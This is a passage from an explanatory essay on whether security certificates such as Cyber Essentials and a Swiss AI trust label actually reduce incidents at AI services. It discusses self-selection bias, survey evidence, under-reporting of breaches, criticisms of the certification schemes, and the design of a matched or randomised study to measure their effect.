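In this example, the certified group makes 79% fewer claims, almost the same as the official figure, even though certification has no effect. The example assumes very strong self-selection. If 70% of the certified organisations and 30% of the others were careful, the certified group would make only 49% fewer claims, and a real benefit from certification would have to explain the rest of the official figure.

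Some evidence suggests that organisations more concerned about security are more likely to seek certification. Certified organisations rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never held the certificate. They also thought they would probably have adopted the controls anyway, and Pye Tait Consulting suggests that they may be "more predisposed" to security. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record, so those that did were hardly typical. Price also matters. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small and medium-sized Danish companies, several participants called the price of certification a major barrier.

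However, 35% of users surveyed said they first got Cyber Essentials mainly because government contracts required it. These organisations didn't necessarily care more about security, so comparing them with similar companies outside government supply chains might be fairer.

### Other evidence on incidents

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It did not try to measure certification's effect on the number of attacks, because attacks can be rare and organisations may be reluctant to disclose them. It considered tracking organisations before and after certification, but chose the comparison survey partly because it was quicker.

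The survey therefore mostly measures opinions. For example, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Organisations without the certificate were similarly confident about their own security, which Pye Tait Consulting says is probably due to overconfidence.

The anniversary speech also claimed that organisations that require their suppliers to have the certificate experience fewer incidents through them. The evaluation, published the same day, offers little support for this. Of the 315 users who answered a question on the subject, 8% had noticed fewer such incidents, 35% had not, and 57% were unsure or found it too difficult to say.

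The evidence for the controls themselves is better. A 2015 study cited in the evaluation found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were mitigated without them. But an organisation can use the controls without a certificate, or get the certificate and then neglect the controls.

Research on breaches outside AI services shows how hard it is to test whether certificates predict better security. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) compares US companies' reports on their internal controls, which are not security certificates, with 213 breaches at 184 listed companies. It also cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is 3 to 30 times the reported number.

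That much under-reporting could reverse a result. Suppose certified services have 10 incidents and report half of them, while the same number of uncertified services have 20 and report a tenth of them. The public record would show 5 incidents at certified services and 2 at uncertified ones, so the safer group would look worse.

Another project, *sec-certs* (2023), matches known vulnerabilities to products certified under two long-established schemes, Common Criteria and FIPS 140. It notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities even in products with high assurance levels. These cases show that certified products can be insecure, but not whether they are more or less secure than similar uncertified ones.

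There appears to be no published comparison of security incidents at certified and uncertified AI services, so nobody can yet say from outcome data whether a certified chatbot is less likely to leak its users' files.

### Criticisms and the scheme owners' replies

**The provider pays the auditor.** Cyber Essentials applicants can choose from more than 340 certification bodies, so they could look for a lenient one. As a safeguard, the scheme trains and licenses these bodies. The Swiss label had a stronger safeguard until SGS took over, because the foundation had the final say.

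There is little direct evidence on whether payment makes these assessors lenient. Several certificate holders praised their assessors' advice, and one large organisation called a close relationship with the assessor "key to being successful". Such a relationship helps an organisation fix its faults, but it could also make the assessor reluctant to fail the organisation. A scheme owner could check for leniency by having a second team retest a random sample of the organisations that each certification body passed.

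**The scope is too narrow.** Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed a certification scheme for trustworthy AI with a Swiss certification company, which they describe in *AI Assessment in Practice*. Of the scheme's 139 objectives, 62 concern human oversight and only 5 cybersecurity. A customer could easily assume that a "trustworthy" system had passed a more thorough security test.

By its own description, Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks, but a basic certificate can be useful without covering everything. A broader certificate, however, may not include the basics. In a small sample of 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

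**Certificates go out of date.** Cyber Essentials requires renewal every year, and its owners also review the controls each year. Yearly renewal is better than the Swiss label's three-year term, though an AI service may change models more than once a year. Neither scheme seems to have published how many certified services would pass a surprise test halfway through the certificate's term.

The criticism that companies only tick boxes has some weight, since a large share of organisations get certified to win contracts. In the evaluation, 76% of users reported taking security measures beyond the required ones, but this figure is self-reported and may again reflect self-selection. Marl International, a lighting company, is a more convincing example. Its IT manager said that the outside assessment for Cyber Essentials Plus found faults the company could then fix. This is only one case, but it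 shows how an audit can improve security even if a company gets it to win a contract.

Box-ticking is harder to detect when outsiders cannot inspect a system. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don’t Trust the Process* that AI companies may be tempted to overstate their systems' performance or their commitment to responsible practices, and that limited outside access makes this easier.

### A study that could measure the effect

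A better study would recruit AI services that are about to apply for a certificate and match each with a service that is not. The two services in each pair should have similar budgets, numbers of users, types of data and connected tools. Both should run their own model or both should rent one, and an initial scan should find a similar number of faults in each.

The researchers would first scan every service before applicants start preparing for the audit, because much of the improvement may happen during that preparation. With the providers' permission, they would look for open model servers, login and recovery pages that don't limit attempts, and software with known vulnerabilities. They would repeat the scans after certification and every few months for two years. The people doing the scans should not know which services have a certificate.

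Suppose the share of services with a serious fault falls from 30% to 12% in the certified group and from 32% to 24% in the other group. The certified group improved by 18 percentage points and the other by 8, so the estimated effect of certification is 10 points. Subtracting the other group's improvement removes the effect of changes that reached both groups, such as a safer default in a popular program.

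Both groups would also report incidents confidentially for two years, using the same definitions. The reports should include how many people each incident affected and how long it lasted, since certification might make incidents smaller without making them rarer. All the services would need similar logs, or the certified ones might report more incidents only because they detect more of them. Reviewers who do not know which services are certified could then classify the reports.

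Incidents are rare, so comparing incident rates requires many services. If 8% of uncertified services and 4% of certified ones had a serious incident within two years, the study would need about 550 services in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A comparison based on scans would need only about 80 per group to detect a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of services with a fault. Researchers could therefore start with scans and add incident data from several schemes later.

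Matching cannot remove every difference, because a provider's attitude to security is hard to measure. A lottery would work better. A government or foundation could offer to pay for audits, choose the winners at random from the services that apply, and let the others have their audits two years later. The researchers should keep every winner in the results, including those that fail the audit or drop out, because counting only the services that passed would reintroduce self-selection.
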